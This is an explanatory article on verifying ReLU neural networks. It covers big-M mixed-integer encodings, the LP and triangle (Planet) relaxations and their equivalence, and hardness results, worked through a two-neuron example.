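# Linear-programming and triangle relaxations of ReLU networks for bounding the worst-case output

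## What is a network's worst-case output, and why bound it?

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set, which is usually infinite. Much of the field deals with networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. For such a network, the problem usually reduces to finding the worst-case output, which is the smallest value that a suitably chosen output takes anywhere in the set. No known method computes this value quickly for every network, so most verifiers compute a provable lower bound instead. A standard way to get one is to replace each ReLU with a few linear inequalities. The linear-programming relaxation includes an extra variable for the on/off state of each ReLU, and eliminating that variable gives an equivalent form called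 the triangle relaxation, or Planet relaxation.

In an early application, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and issue an advisory such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict". Among other properties, the team proved that 42 of the networks never issue "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. No number of simulated encounters could have proved this, because the possible encounters form a continuum.

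### The network and its allowed inputs

A feed-forward ReLU network works in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias), and applies the ReLU to the result. The number entering the ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation, a, and the number leaving it is the post-activation, h = max(a, 0). The last layer takes a weighted sum but applies no ReLU. Notation differs between papers; for example, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) puts a hat on the pre-activation, while *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts it on the post-activation.

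The allowed inputs normally form a box around a reference input, such as a photograph, in which each coordinate can change by at most some ε in either direction. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) also covers more general shapes, but a box has the advantage that linear inequalities describe it exactly.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show nearly everything that matters. Let x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let

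a1 = x1 + x2 + 1,  a2 = x1 − x2 + 1,  h1 = max(a1, 0),  h2 = max(a2, 0),  f = 4.6 − h1 − h2.

At the centre of the box, where both inputs are 0, both pre-activations equal 1 and f = 2.6.

### From a property to the sign of a minimum

The constant 4.6 comes from the property to be checked. Suppose the two neurons feed a device that fails if h1 + h2 exceeds 4.6. This requirement is linear in the network's outputs. To check that a weighted sum c·y of the outputs y is always at least b, Bunel and colleagues append one more linear layer with weights c and bias −b. In the example, c = (−1, −1) and b = −4.6, so the appended layer computes 4.6 − h1 − h2. The property holds exactly when this new output is never negative.

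Checking a classifier's robustness can be posed as the same kind of problem. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest, so the appended layer computes the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival. With ten labels there are nine rivals, and so nine minimisations, unless the differences are combined into a single output. Bunel and colleagues combine them with extra units that compute maxima, which can be built from a few more ReLUs.

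After this step every problem has the same standard form, which Zhang and colleagues write as

f* = min f(x) over all allowed inputs x,

with the property proven if f* ≥ 0. The size of f* carries information too, since a positive f* is the margin by which the property holds.

Enlarging the box can lower f* but never raise it, so f* may go from positive to negative at some size. For example, on one of the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found an input near a test point that changed the advisory when each coordinate could move by up to 0.05, and proved that no such input exists when the limit is 0.025. Larger boxes also take longer to verify. At another test point, where the advisory never changed, the proof took 6 seconds for a limit of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a limit of 0.1.

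### The true minimum of the example

We can find f* by hand for the two-neuron network. Minimising f means maximising h1 + h2, which is convex because each ReLU is the larger of two linear functions. This means its graph along any straight line is straight or bends upwards, so on an interval it is largest at one of the ends. From any point of the box, we can therefore hold x2 fixed and move x1 to one of its ends without reducing the sum, then do the same with x2 to reach a corner. So we only need to check the four corners. The sum is 4 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), where f = 0.6, and 1 at the other two corners, where f = 3.6. Hence f* = 0.6, and the property holds.

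This shortcut relies on both neurons entering f with a minus sign. In a trained network the signs are mixed, f bends both ways, and the minimum can lie away from the corners. The method that always works goes through the on/off patterns of the neurons. Once one fixes which neurons are on (pre-activation at least 0) and which are off (at most 0), every ReLU becomes linear, and so does f:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | f in this region | Smallest value |
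|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2.6 − 2x1 | 0.6, wherever x1 = 1 |
| on | off | 3.6 − x1 − x2 | 2.6, at (0, 1) |
| off | on | 3.6 − x1 + x2 | 2.6, at (0, −1) |
| off | off | 4.6 | 4.6, at (−1, 0), the region's only point |

Each row is a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, and commercial solvers handle very large ones. The smallest entry in the last column is 0.6, as before. This minimum occurs along a whole edge of the box, and the corner check found the two ends of that edge.

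### Stable and unstable neurons

Often much of this case analysis is unnecessary, because some neurons never switch within the box. To find them, a verifier needs pre-activation bounds, which are numbers l and u such that l ≤ a ≤ u for every allowed input. Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. It finds the lower bound of a weighted sum by setting each input with a positive weight to its smallest value and each input with a negative weight to its largest value. For the upper bound, it does the reverse. The ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)], and the calculation repeats layer by layer, with these intervals as the next layer's inputs.

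In the example, a1 = x1 + x2 + 1 lies between −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The range of a2 = x1 − x2 + 1 is also [−1, 3], with the lower bound at x2 = 1 and the upper bound at x2 = −1.

A neuron with l ≥ 0 is on for every allowed input, and a neuron with u ≤ 0 is off for every allowed input. Both are stable, and a linear expression can replace either one exactly. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable because the bounds don't determine whether it is on or off. Both neurons of the example are unstable. If the box shrinks to [−0.4, 0.4] in each coordinate, both pre-activations lie in [0.2, 1.8], so both neurons are stable. Then f is 2.6 − 2x1 on the whole box, with minimum 1.8, and there are no separate cases to check. This is probably a good part of why the aircraft proofs were so much faster on small boxes.

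Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on the bounds as well as on the network. Interval arithmetic can give a range wider than the true one, so a neuron that never switches between active and inactive may still be classed as unstable. Tighter bounds would show that it is stable, but they take more computation.

### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

Each unstable neuron doubles the number of patterns, so k of them give up to 2^k linear programs. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical solvers avoid most of these programs. Katz and colleagues report that their solver nested its case splits at most 69 deep in their main experiments. Even so, proving one property on 41 of the networks took about 1.5 million splits, and the solver ran out of time on four others.

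Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which limits how much a better algorithm can help. A violating input is quick to check once found, but a method that could always find one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to be true, and the puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Let q1, q2 and q3 be the values of a clause's three conditions, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one condition is true, and 0 if none is. One ReLU thus checks one clause, and the sum over all clauses reaches the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution.

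Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired two flaws in the original argument. First, network inputs are real numbers, so the translation has to rule out values strictly between 0 and 1, but the extra ReLUs meant to do this let such values through. The repair uses max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which on the interval from 0 to 1 reaches ½ only at the two ends. Second, the argument claimed that a violating input is quick to check, but nobody had shown that such an input can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on and use a linear program to check whether a violating input produces that pattern. The original result still holds, and they strengthen it by showing that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the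 number of ReLUs, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time when that number is bounded.

Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-hard, as *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) explains. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network once on the input that causes it, but complexity theorists do not expect every true property to have a comparably short proof. The paper also shows that the hardness persists even for two-layer networks with one output, on any input set that contains an open region, as a box does.

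The corner trick doesn't make the problem easy in general either. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a network that takes one input between 0 and 1 for each node of a graph and sums max(0, xi − xj) + max(0, xj − xi), which equals |xi − xj|, over all edges. By the earlier sliding argument, the total is largest at a corner, where every node has the value 0 or 1. The maximum is therefore the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the nodes into two groups. Finding it is Max-Cut, another classic hard problem. Subtracting the total from a constant gives the same form as the running example, a constant minus a sum of ReLUs. That example is easy only because its two inputs give a box with four corners, whereas a box with d inputs has 2^d corners.

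Soltanalian tests whether verification is hard only for networks with finely balanced weights by adding random noise to every weight and bias. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time, no verifier that always gives the right answer can run in expected polynomial time on every network perturbed this way. The theorem concerns the worst choice of starting network, so it leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

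Finding even an approximate minimum is hard in general. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that, for networks only four neurons wide that run repeatedly on their own output, it is NP-hard to approximate the worst-case output within any fixed additive error below ¼. So unless P = NP, every fast method of bounding f* gives poor bounds on some networks.

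### Bounds from above and from below

We can bound f* from above or below without computing it. An attack searches for bad inputs, typically by following the slope of f downhill. Any input x it finds has f(x) ≥ f*, so an attack gives an upper bound on the minimum. In the example, f falls as x1 grows, so a search that starts at the centre moves to x1 = 1 and stops at 0.6. This is the true minimum, but the search doesn't prove it. The positive value means only that this search found no violation, whereas a negative value would have settled the question because x would be a counterexample.

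Proving the property requires a certified lower bound, which is a number known to be no greater than f*. If this bound is at least zero, the property holds.

Such bounds come from relaxation. The pairs (a, h) that a ReLU allows do not form a convex set, which is a set that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The pairs (−1, 0) and (3, 3) both satisfy h = max(a, 0), but their midpoint (1, 1.5) does not, because the ReLU maps 1 to 1. Linear inequalities on a and h can only describe convex sets, so no list of them describes the ReLU exactly. A relaxation replaces the true set of pairs with a larger one that linear inequalities can describe. The relaxed problem then minimizes over every real behaviour of the network and some that the network can never produce, so its optimum is at most f*.

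A verifier built this way is sound, which Liu and colleagues define to mean that any property it reports as holding does hold. It is not complete, since a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where one exists. With a relaxation, a negative optimum may come from a real violation or only from candidates that the relaxation added, so the verifier must return "unknown", as Zhang and colleagues note.

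In the field's annual competition, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, which involves rounding, whereas f* is defined using exact real numbers. An input that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earns its points, but it does not count as refuting another tool's proof.

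Interval arithmetic gives a crude certified lower bound. In the example each post-activation lies in [0, 3], so f ≥ 4.6 − 3 − 3 = −1.4. This bound is correct but loose because it allows h1 = h2 = 3. No input produces both values, since the first neuron reaches 3 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). The bounds place f* between −1.4 and 0.6, which leaves its sign undetermined. A verifier with no better bound would have to answer "unknown", even though the property holds with a margin of 0.6. The interval bound is 2 below the true minimum, and a relaxation whose bound is no more than 0.6 below it would be enough to prove the property.

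## How do linear constraints replace the binary ReLU indicators?

Interval arithmetic gave the bound −1.4 because it kept a range for each post-activation but dropped its link to the pre-activation. A tighter relaxation has to keep that link. The usual method starts by describing the network exactly as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Removing the whole-number requirement leaves a linear program.

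### An exact encoding of one neuron

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. Two linear inequalities follow directly from h = max(a, 0), namely h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. They stop h from falling below the ReLU's value, but nothing yet stops it from rising above. The encoding supplies the missing upper limits with the help of a ReLU indicator z, a variable that is 1 when the ReLU passes its input on and 0 when it outputs zero:

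h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ u·z,  h ≤ a − l(1 − z),  z ∈ {0, 1}.

The equation h = z·a would also work as an upper limit, but it multiplies two variables, which isn't allowed in a linear constraint. The term u·z is allowed because u is a constant that the verifier computes beforehand.

Suppose z = 0. Then h ≤ u·z becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0. Since h ≥ a, the pre-activation a can't be positive, so the neuron is off. The remaining inequality becomes 0 ≤ a − l, which holds because l is a lower bound on a.

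Now suppose z = 1. Then h ≤ a − l(1 − z) becomes h ≤ a, which together with h ≥ a gives h = a. Since h ≥ 0, the pre-activation can't be negative, so the neuron is on. The inequality h ≤ u·z becomes h ≤ u, which again adds no restriction. Each value of z therefore forces one branch of the ReLU. Both values are possible only when a = 0, and then h = 0 either way.

For the first neuron of the running example, l = −1 and u = 3, so the upper limits are h ≤ 3z and h ≤ a + 1 − z. At the input (1, 0) the pre-activation is 2. Setting z = 0 would require h to be at least 2 and at most 0, which is impossible, so z must be 1 and h must be 2.

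A stable neuron needs no indicator, because h = a describes it exactly if it is always on, and h = 0 does if it is always off. Both of the example's neurons are stable on the smaller box [−0.4, 0.4], so the encoding there has no whole-number variables and is a linear program.

### From one constant to two

Operations researchers call this kind of encoding big-M. M is a constant large enough that an inequality containing it has no effect when the indicator switches it off. Four groups published versions for ReLU networks between May and December 2017, and they differ mainly in their choice of M.

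The simplest choice is one constant M for the whole network. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used upper limits that amount to h ≤ M·z and h ≤ a + M(1 − z), with M "sufficiently large". (Their indicator is reversed, with 1 for off.) They wanted to know whether a network could produce a given unwanted output, so their program had constraints but nothing to minimise. One test case was a controller with 48 ReLUs that balances a pole on a moving cart. Rounding in the solver could make a reachable output appear unreachable, so they allowed a small violation of each ReLU constraint that contains the variable a, minimised the total violation, and accepted a solution if that total stayed below a tolerance, usually 0.000001.

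*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) computes a separate M for each neuron with interval arithmetic. It uses the same M in both upper limits, so M must be at least as large as both u and −l. For the example's neurons, M = 3, although −l is only 1. The encoding also includes a ≤ M·z and a ≥ −M(1 − z), which are redundant because the first follows from a ≤ h ≤ M·z and the second from 0 ≤ h ≤ a + M(1 − z). When a neuron's bounds show that it is always on or always off, a single linear equation replaces the whole set.

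As long as z is 0 or 1, any sufficiently large M gives the same solutions. Cheng and colleagues explain that M should still be kept small because solvers relax z while searching for a solution, and a large M makes that relaxation weak.

The version with u in one limit and −l in the other comes from Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. They used it to find the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier choose a particular wrong label. On a network with 72 ReLUs, even their slowest run took less time than an earlier solver's median of two to three days on a network of the same size. They got the earlier solver's figure by personal communication, so the comparison is rough. A later version of the paper, retitled *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, estimates from ablation tests that the verifier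 would run several orders of magnitude faster than three others that lack separate constants.

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, reached an equivalent encoding by writing the pre-activation as a difference, a = h − s, where h is its positive part and s its negative part, both at least 0. These conditions alone don't determine h, because adding the same amount to h and s leaves a unchanged. The indicator z determines h by forcing either h or s to be zero. In the notation used here, the constraints are h ≤ u·z and s ≤ −l(1 − z), and substituting s = h − a gives the four inequalities above.

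Solvers also accept the rule "if z = 0 then h = 0" without a big-M constant. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, note that this avoids having to find bounds but tends to produce very hard problems. The big-M form has remained the most common, according to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025). Outside verification, *EnerGNN* (2026) uses the same four inequalities, with indicators for unstable neurons only, to minimise a learned energy function over the solutions of a combinatorial problem.

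### What a fractional indicator permits

The linear-programming relaxation keeps every constraint except z ∈ {0, 1}, which it replaces with 0 ≤ z ≤ 1. Since l and u are constants, all the constraints are then linear in x, a, h and z, so the result is a linear program.

Every real execution of the network still satisfies the relaxation. Running the network on any allowed input gives values for each a and h. If we set z = 1 for each unstable neuron with a positive pre-activation and z = 0 for the others, these values satisfy the MIP by the case analysis above. They also satisfy the relaxation, because 0 and 1 both lie in the interval from 0 to 1. Fischetti and Jo note that the MIP is therefore always feasible, which is unusual for big-M models, where even finding one feasible solution can be hard. However, fixing the indicators before choosing an input may leave few or no matching inputs. In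 the example, setting z = 0 for both neurons leaves only the point (−1, 0).

The relaxation also admits values that no execution produces. At the input (1, 0), where a = 2 for the first neuron, the lower limit on h is 2 and the upper limits are 3z and 3 − z:

| z | 3z | 3 − z | Values of h permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2 to 2.1 |
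| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2 to 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2 to 2.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 only |

As z rises, the limit 3z rises and 3 − z falls, so h can be largest where they cross, at z = 0.75. There h can reach 2.25, although the ReLU gives 2. The second neuron also has a = 2 at this input, so its post-activation can reach 2.25 as well. The relaxation therefore allows f = 4.6 − 2.25 − 2.25 = 0.1 at an input where the network outputs 0.6.

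For a single neuron with a given pre-activation, h can exceed the ReLU's value but never fall below it, because the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a don't involve z. Grimstad and Andersson observe that h can exceed it even when the neuron should be off. At the input (−1, −0.5), the first neuron has a = −0.5 and should output 0. Its upper limits are 3z and 0.5 − z, which cross at z = 0.125, so h can be as large as 0.375. In Fischetti and Jo's terms, h and s are then both positive, which the binary indicator ruled out.

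A fractional value such as z = 0.75 is better read as a weight in an average than as a probability or as "three-quarters on". When z lies strictly between 0 and 1, the relaxed values of a and h are the average of an "on" case with weight z and an "off" case with weight 1 − z. In the "on" case, the pre-activation and post-activation both equal h/z. In the "off" case, the pre-activation is (a − h)/(1 − z) and the post-activation is 0. The four inequalities permit exactly these averages, because h ≥ 0 and h ≤ u·z keep h/z between 0 and u, while h ≥ a and h ≤ a − l(1 − z) keep (a − h)/(1 − z) between l and 0.

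For a = 2, h = 2.25 and z = 0.75, the relaxation averages an "on" case with a = 3 and an "off" case with a = −1, giving them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The average pre-activation is 0.75(3) + 0.25(−1) = 2, which is correct, but the average output is 0.75(3) + 0.25(0) = 2.25, which is higher than the true output of 2. The relaxation does not require either case to occur at the input (1, 0), and neither does, since the neuron reaches 3 only at the corner (1, 1) and −1 only at the corner (−1, −1).

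### The linear program for a whole network

In a deeper network, the program repeats the same pattern layer by layer. Let the network have L layers of weights, and let W⁽ⁱ⁾ and b⁽ⁱ⁾ be the weights and biases of layer i. Write h⁽⁰⁾ for the input x. In the layout that Zhang and colleagues use, the program is:

- Minimise the single output f = a⁽ᴸ⁾.
- For each input coordinate, keep x within its lower and upper limits.
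- For each layer i from 1 to L, require a⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾.
- For each hidden neuron that is always on, require h = a.
- For each hidden neuron that is always off, require h = 0.
- For each unstable neuron, require h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·z, h ≤ a − l(1 − z) and 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, with that neuron's own l and u.

Replacing 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 with z ∈ {0, 1} gives back the exact MIP, whose minimum is f*. For the two-neuron network, the program is

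minimise f = 4.6 − h1 − h2
subject to −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,
a1 = x1 + x2 + 1, a2 = x1 − x2 + 1,
h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ a1, h1 ≤ 3z1, h1 ≤ a1 + 1 − z1, 0 ≤ z1 ≤ 1,
h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ a2, h2 ≤ 3z2, h2 ≤ a2 + 1 − z2, 0 ≤ z2 ≤ 1.

The size is easy to count. Suppose there are d inputs and N hidden neurons, of which k are unstable:

| Part of the program | Variables | Constraints | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
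| Inputs | d | 2d | 2 variables, 4 constraints |
| Pre-activations and output | N + 1 | N + 1 | 3 variables, 3 constraints |
| Post-activations of stable neurons | N − k | N − k | none |
| Post-activations of unstable neurons | k | 4k | 2 variables, 8 constraints |
| Indicators | k | 2k | 2 variables, 4 constraints |
| Total | d + 2N + k + 1 | 2d + 2N + 5k + 1 | 9 variables, 19 constraints |

The constraints 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 follow from the other four, because 0 ≤ h ≤ u·z makes z at least 0 and a ≤ h ≤ a − l(1 − z) makes it at most 1. Dropping these redundant constraints leaves 15 in the example. Substituting the equations for a1, a2 and f removes three more constraints and three variables. Either way, the numbers of variables and constraints grow in proportion to the number of inputs and neurons. The number of weights, which the program also has to store, can grow faster, since two successive layers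 of 1,000 neurons each may have a million weights between them.

### Polynomial time against the worst case

This linear program can be solved in time polynomial in its size, whereas solving MIPs is NP-hard in general (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*). The exact encoding can't avoid this difficulty because its minimum is f*, and in the worst case a solver may still have to consider a number of on/off patterns that grows exponentially with k.

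One network in the later version of Tjeng and Tedrake's paper classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has 4,804 ReLUs. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, an average of about 121 ReLUs might be unstable. By the formulas above, the linear program for one rival label would have about 10,500 variables and 11,800 constraints, while 121 binary indicators have more than 10³⁶ combinations. The MIP-based verifier still took only 3.5 seconds per image on average, so it must have ruled out nearly all of these combinations without examining them individually.

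The running time depends much more on the number of possibly unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network. Another network with the same architecture but different training had about 546 possibly unstable ReLUs, and the average time rose to 136 seconds. A network with 48,064 ReLUs took 46 seconds, while one with 500 took 312 seconds, although both had similar numbers of possibly unstable ReLUs (about 312 and 298, respectively). The number of rival labels also mattered. Simple bounds ruled out almost seven of the nine rivals in advance for the larger network, but none for the smaller one.

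On other problems, the exponential growth shows up quickly. Fischetti and Jo also looked for the smallest change that would make a digit classifier choose a particular wrong label, but they let pixels change without limit, so probably few of their neurons were stable. Before they tightened the bounds, a commercial solver finished every problem on a 24-ReLU network, in about a second on average. Within five minutes, it finished 64 per cent of the problems on a 46-ReLU network and 7 per cent on a 70-ReLU network.

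After finding a good solution, a solver can spend much of its time proving optimality. In Tjeng and Tedrake's ten slowest runs on the 72-ReLU network, the solver found an image change within 10 per cent of the smallest possible size in under 300 seconds, but the slowest run took more than 30,000 seconds to finish. Their solver first relaxes every indicator, which gives a valid lower bound, and then raises that bound by splitting the problem into cases. A verifier that stops after the first step avoids the exponential search, but Zhou and colleagues consider even the linear program too computationally demanding for large networks.

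## What is the triangle relaxation, and is it tighter than the LP relaxation?

The triangle relaxation constrains a and h directly, whereas the LP relaxation keeps an indicator z for every unstable neuron and lets it take fractional values. No convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter than the triangle, but the LP relaxation gives the same bound if both programs use the same pre-activation bounds l and u and the LP relaxation uses u and −l as its two constants. The bounds can differ if the encoding uses one constant instead of two, or if it includes added constraints that link the indicators of different neurons.

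### Three inequalities for one neuron

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, approximated each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The lower limits are the same as in the MIP encoding. The upper limit is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. These limits enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the triangle relaxation its name. It is also called the Planet relaxation, after the verifier that Ehlers built around it.

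Both neurons of the running example have l = −1 and u = 3, so the upper limit on h is 0.75(a + 1) for each. At a = 2 this limit is 2.25, the same as in the LP relaxation.

The three inequalities already imply l ≤ a ≤ u, so the program needs no separate constraints for these bounds. Since h ≥ 0, the upper limit on h, u(a − l)/(u − l), must be at least 0, which requires a ≥ l. Since h ≥ a, the upper limit must also be at least a, so a(u − l) ≤ u(a − l). This simplifies to −l·a ≤ −l·u, and dividing by the positive number −l gives a ≤ u. In the first hidden layer these bounds exclude nothing, because the input box already keeps each pre-activation within its range. In deeper layers, if l and u came from a more accurate method, the relaxed values from earlier layers may combine to give a pre-activation outside [l, u], which the triangle excludes.

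The upper limit on h depends on both l and u. Ehlers's approximation for max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, doesn't use the inputs' upper bounds. It limits the output to the sum of the inputs, minus the sum of their lower bounds, plus the largest of those lower bounds. A ReLU is a max-pooling unit with inputs a and 0, so the formula gives h ≤ a − l. In the example, this would allow h = 3 at a = 2, instead of 2.25. Using u reduces the slope of the line from 1 to u/(u − l), here 0.75.

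### What the triangle does in Planet

Planet combines a linear-programming solver with a SAT solver, which searches for true/false assignments that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Here the assignments represent which neurons are on and which are off. The SAT solver tentatively sets these states one at a time, and the linear program tests whether a violation of the property is still possible. In that program, a neuron set to "on" satisfies h = a with a ≥ 0, one set to "off" satisfies h = 0 with a ≤ 0, and every other unstable neuron keeps its triangle.

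If the linear program has no solution, no allowed input violates the property while producing the states guessed so far. This holds whether the other neurons are on or off, because their triangles cover both cases. Planet can therefore discard every on/off pattern containing those guesses after solving one linear program. It then looks for a smaller group of these guesses that still rules out a solution, because a smaller group eliminates more patterns. It passes that group to the SAT solver as a combination to avoid.

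The triangle's shape helps even when the program has a solution, because a relaxed post-activation can be too high but never too low. Planet therefore chooses an objective that pushes the undecided post-activations down, and many of them then exactly equal the value that the ReLU would give. In a network without max pooling, if the smallest possible total of the undecided post-activations is still positive, Planet can also derive the rule that at least one of those neurons must be on.

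Ehlers tested Planet on 500 problems about a network that predicts whether two moving vehicles will collide, with a limit of one hour per problem. He compared it with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, and Yices, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic. Both took too long for practical use until he added the linear constraints Planet had computed. With them, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most problems and Yices was still slower, counting the time needed to compute the constraints. The comparison is a little unfair to Yices, which uses exact arithmetic while the others round.

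On a handwritten-digit network, Planet proved in under two minutes that a particular image of a 3 would not be classified as a 4 if each pixel away from the border changed by at most 8 per cent of the brightness range. For changes of up to 12 per cent, it returned no answer within four hours. Larger changes to the input widen the interval [l, u], and the triangle's area is −l·u/2, so doubling both bounds makes it four times as large. The larger triangles and the larger number of neurons that can switch between active and inactive probably account for some of the difference in running time.

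### Why no smaller convex set is possible

Bunel and colleagues describe Ehlers's constraints as the convex hull of the ReLU, meaning the smallest convex set that contains its graph on [l, u]. To prove this, we must show that the triangle contains the graph and that every convex set containing the graph also contains the triangle.

Every point on the graph has h = max(a, 0) with l ≤ a ≤ u, so h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. If a ≤ 0, then h = 0, and the upper limit u(a − l)/(u − l) is at least 0 because a ≥ l. If a > 0, then h = a, and the condition a ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l) reduces to a ≤ u by the same algebra as before. The triangle therefore contains the whole graph, and it is convex because linear inequalities define it.

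For the other half, note that all three corners of the triangle lie on the graph. A convex set that contains the corners must contain every weighted average of them. It remains to show that each point (a, h) of the triangle is such an average, and the weights are easy to write down:

- h/u on the corner (u, u)
- (h − a)/(−l) on the corner (l, 0)
- 1 − h/u − (h − a)/(−l) on the corner (0, 0).

These weights add up to 1 and give the right point. Only the corner (u, u) contributes to the post-activation, which is (h/u)·u = h. The pre-activation is (h/u)·u + l(h − a)/(−l) = h − (h − a) = a. The weights must also be nonnegative, and each of the three inequalities guarantees this for one of them. The weight on (u, u) is nonnegative because h ≥ 0, and the weight on (l, 0) is nonnegative because h ≥ a. Multiplying the last weight by the positive number −l·u shows that it is nonnegative exactly when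 h(u − l) ≤ u(a − l), which is the upper limit on h.

In the running example, the point (2, 2.1) is a weighted average of (3, 3), (−1, 0) and (0, 0), with weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The average pre-activation is 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2, and the average post-activation is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

Therefore, any further linear inequality in this neuron's a and h that tightens the relaxation would also exclude a pair that the ReLU produces somewhere on [l, u]. This holds for a fixed interval [l, u]; if the pre-activation actually stays within a narrower range, tighter bounds give a smaller triangle.

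The hull also treats each non-linearity independently, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) state in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. At the input (1, 0) of the running example, both neurons can reach h = 2.25 by averaging a = 3 with a = −1, but they take these values at different corners of the input box, so no common set of inputs produces both averages. A relaxation can therefore be the best possible for each neuron and still give a bound below the network's true minimum.

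### Eliminating the indicator

To compare the two programs, fix a neuron's pre-activation a and ask how large h can be in the LP relaxation. As in the example at a = 2, h can be largest where its two upper limits cross, because u·z rises with z and a − l(1 − z) falls:

u·z = a − l + l·z, so z(u − l) = a − l and z = (a − l)/(u − l).

At this value of z, both limits equal u(a − l)/(u − l), which is Ehlers's upper limit, as Bunel and colleagues show. The lower limits on h don't involve z and are the same in both programs.

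Deleting the indicators thus turns every solution of the LP relaxation into a solution of the triangle relaxation. Conversely, setting z = (a − l)/(u − l) for each unstable neuron turns any solution of the triangle relaxation into a solution of the LP relaxation. This z lies between 0 and 1 because l ≤ a ≤ u, and with it h satisfies both of its upper limits. Each indicator appears only in its own neuron's constraints, so its value doesn't affect the rest of the network.

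In both directions the inputs, pre-activations and post-activations stay the same, and so does f, because it doesn't depend on z. The two programs therefore have the same optimum for any number of layers. Zhang and colleagues call the triangle form an equivalent linear program and use one symbol for both optima.

A verifier may also compute the bounds l and u for later layers by solving the relaxation of the earlier ones. The two programs still give the same result, because they have the same optimum on each of these smaller problems and so produce the same l and u at every layer.

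The elimination also shows what the fractional indicator z means geometrically. For a given pair (a, h), z can take any value from h/u to 1 − (h − a)/(−l). The lower end is the weight on the corner (u, u), and the upper end is 1 minus the weight on (l, 0). The length of the range is therefore the weight on (0, 0), where the neuron can be counted as either on or off. For the point (2, 2.1), z can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. For (2, 2.25), on the upper edge of the triangle, z must be 0.75.

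Dropping the indicators makes the program smaller, though often not by much. In the running example, it cuts the variables from 9 to 7 and the constraints from 19 to 13. For Tjeng and Tedrake's digit network, it removes about 120 variables and 360 constraints, out of more than 10,000 of each.

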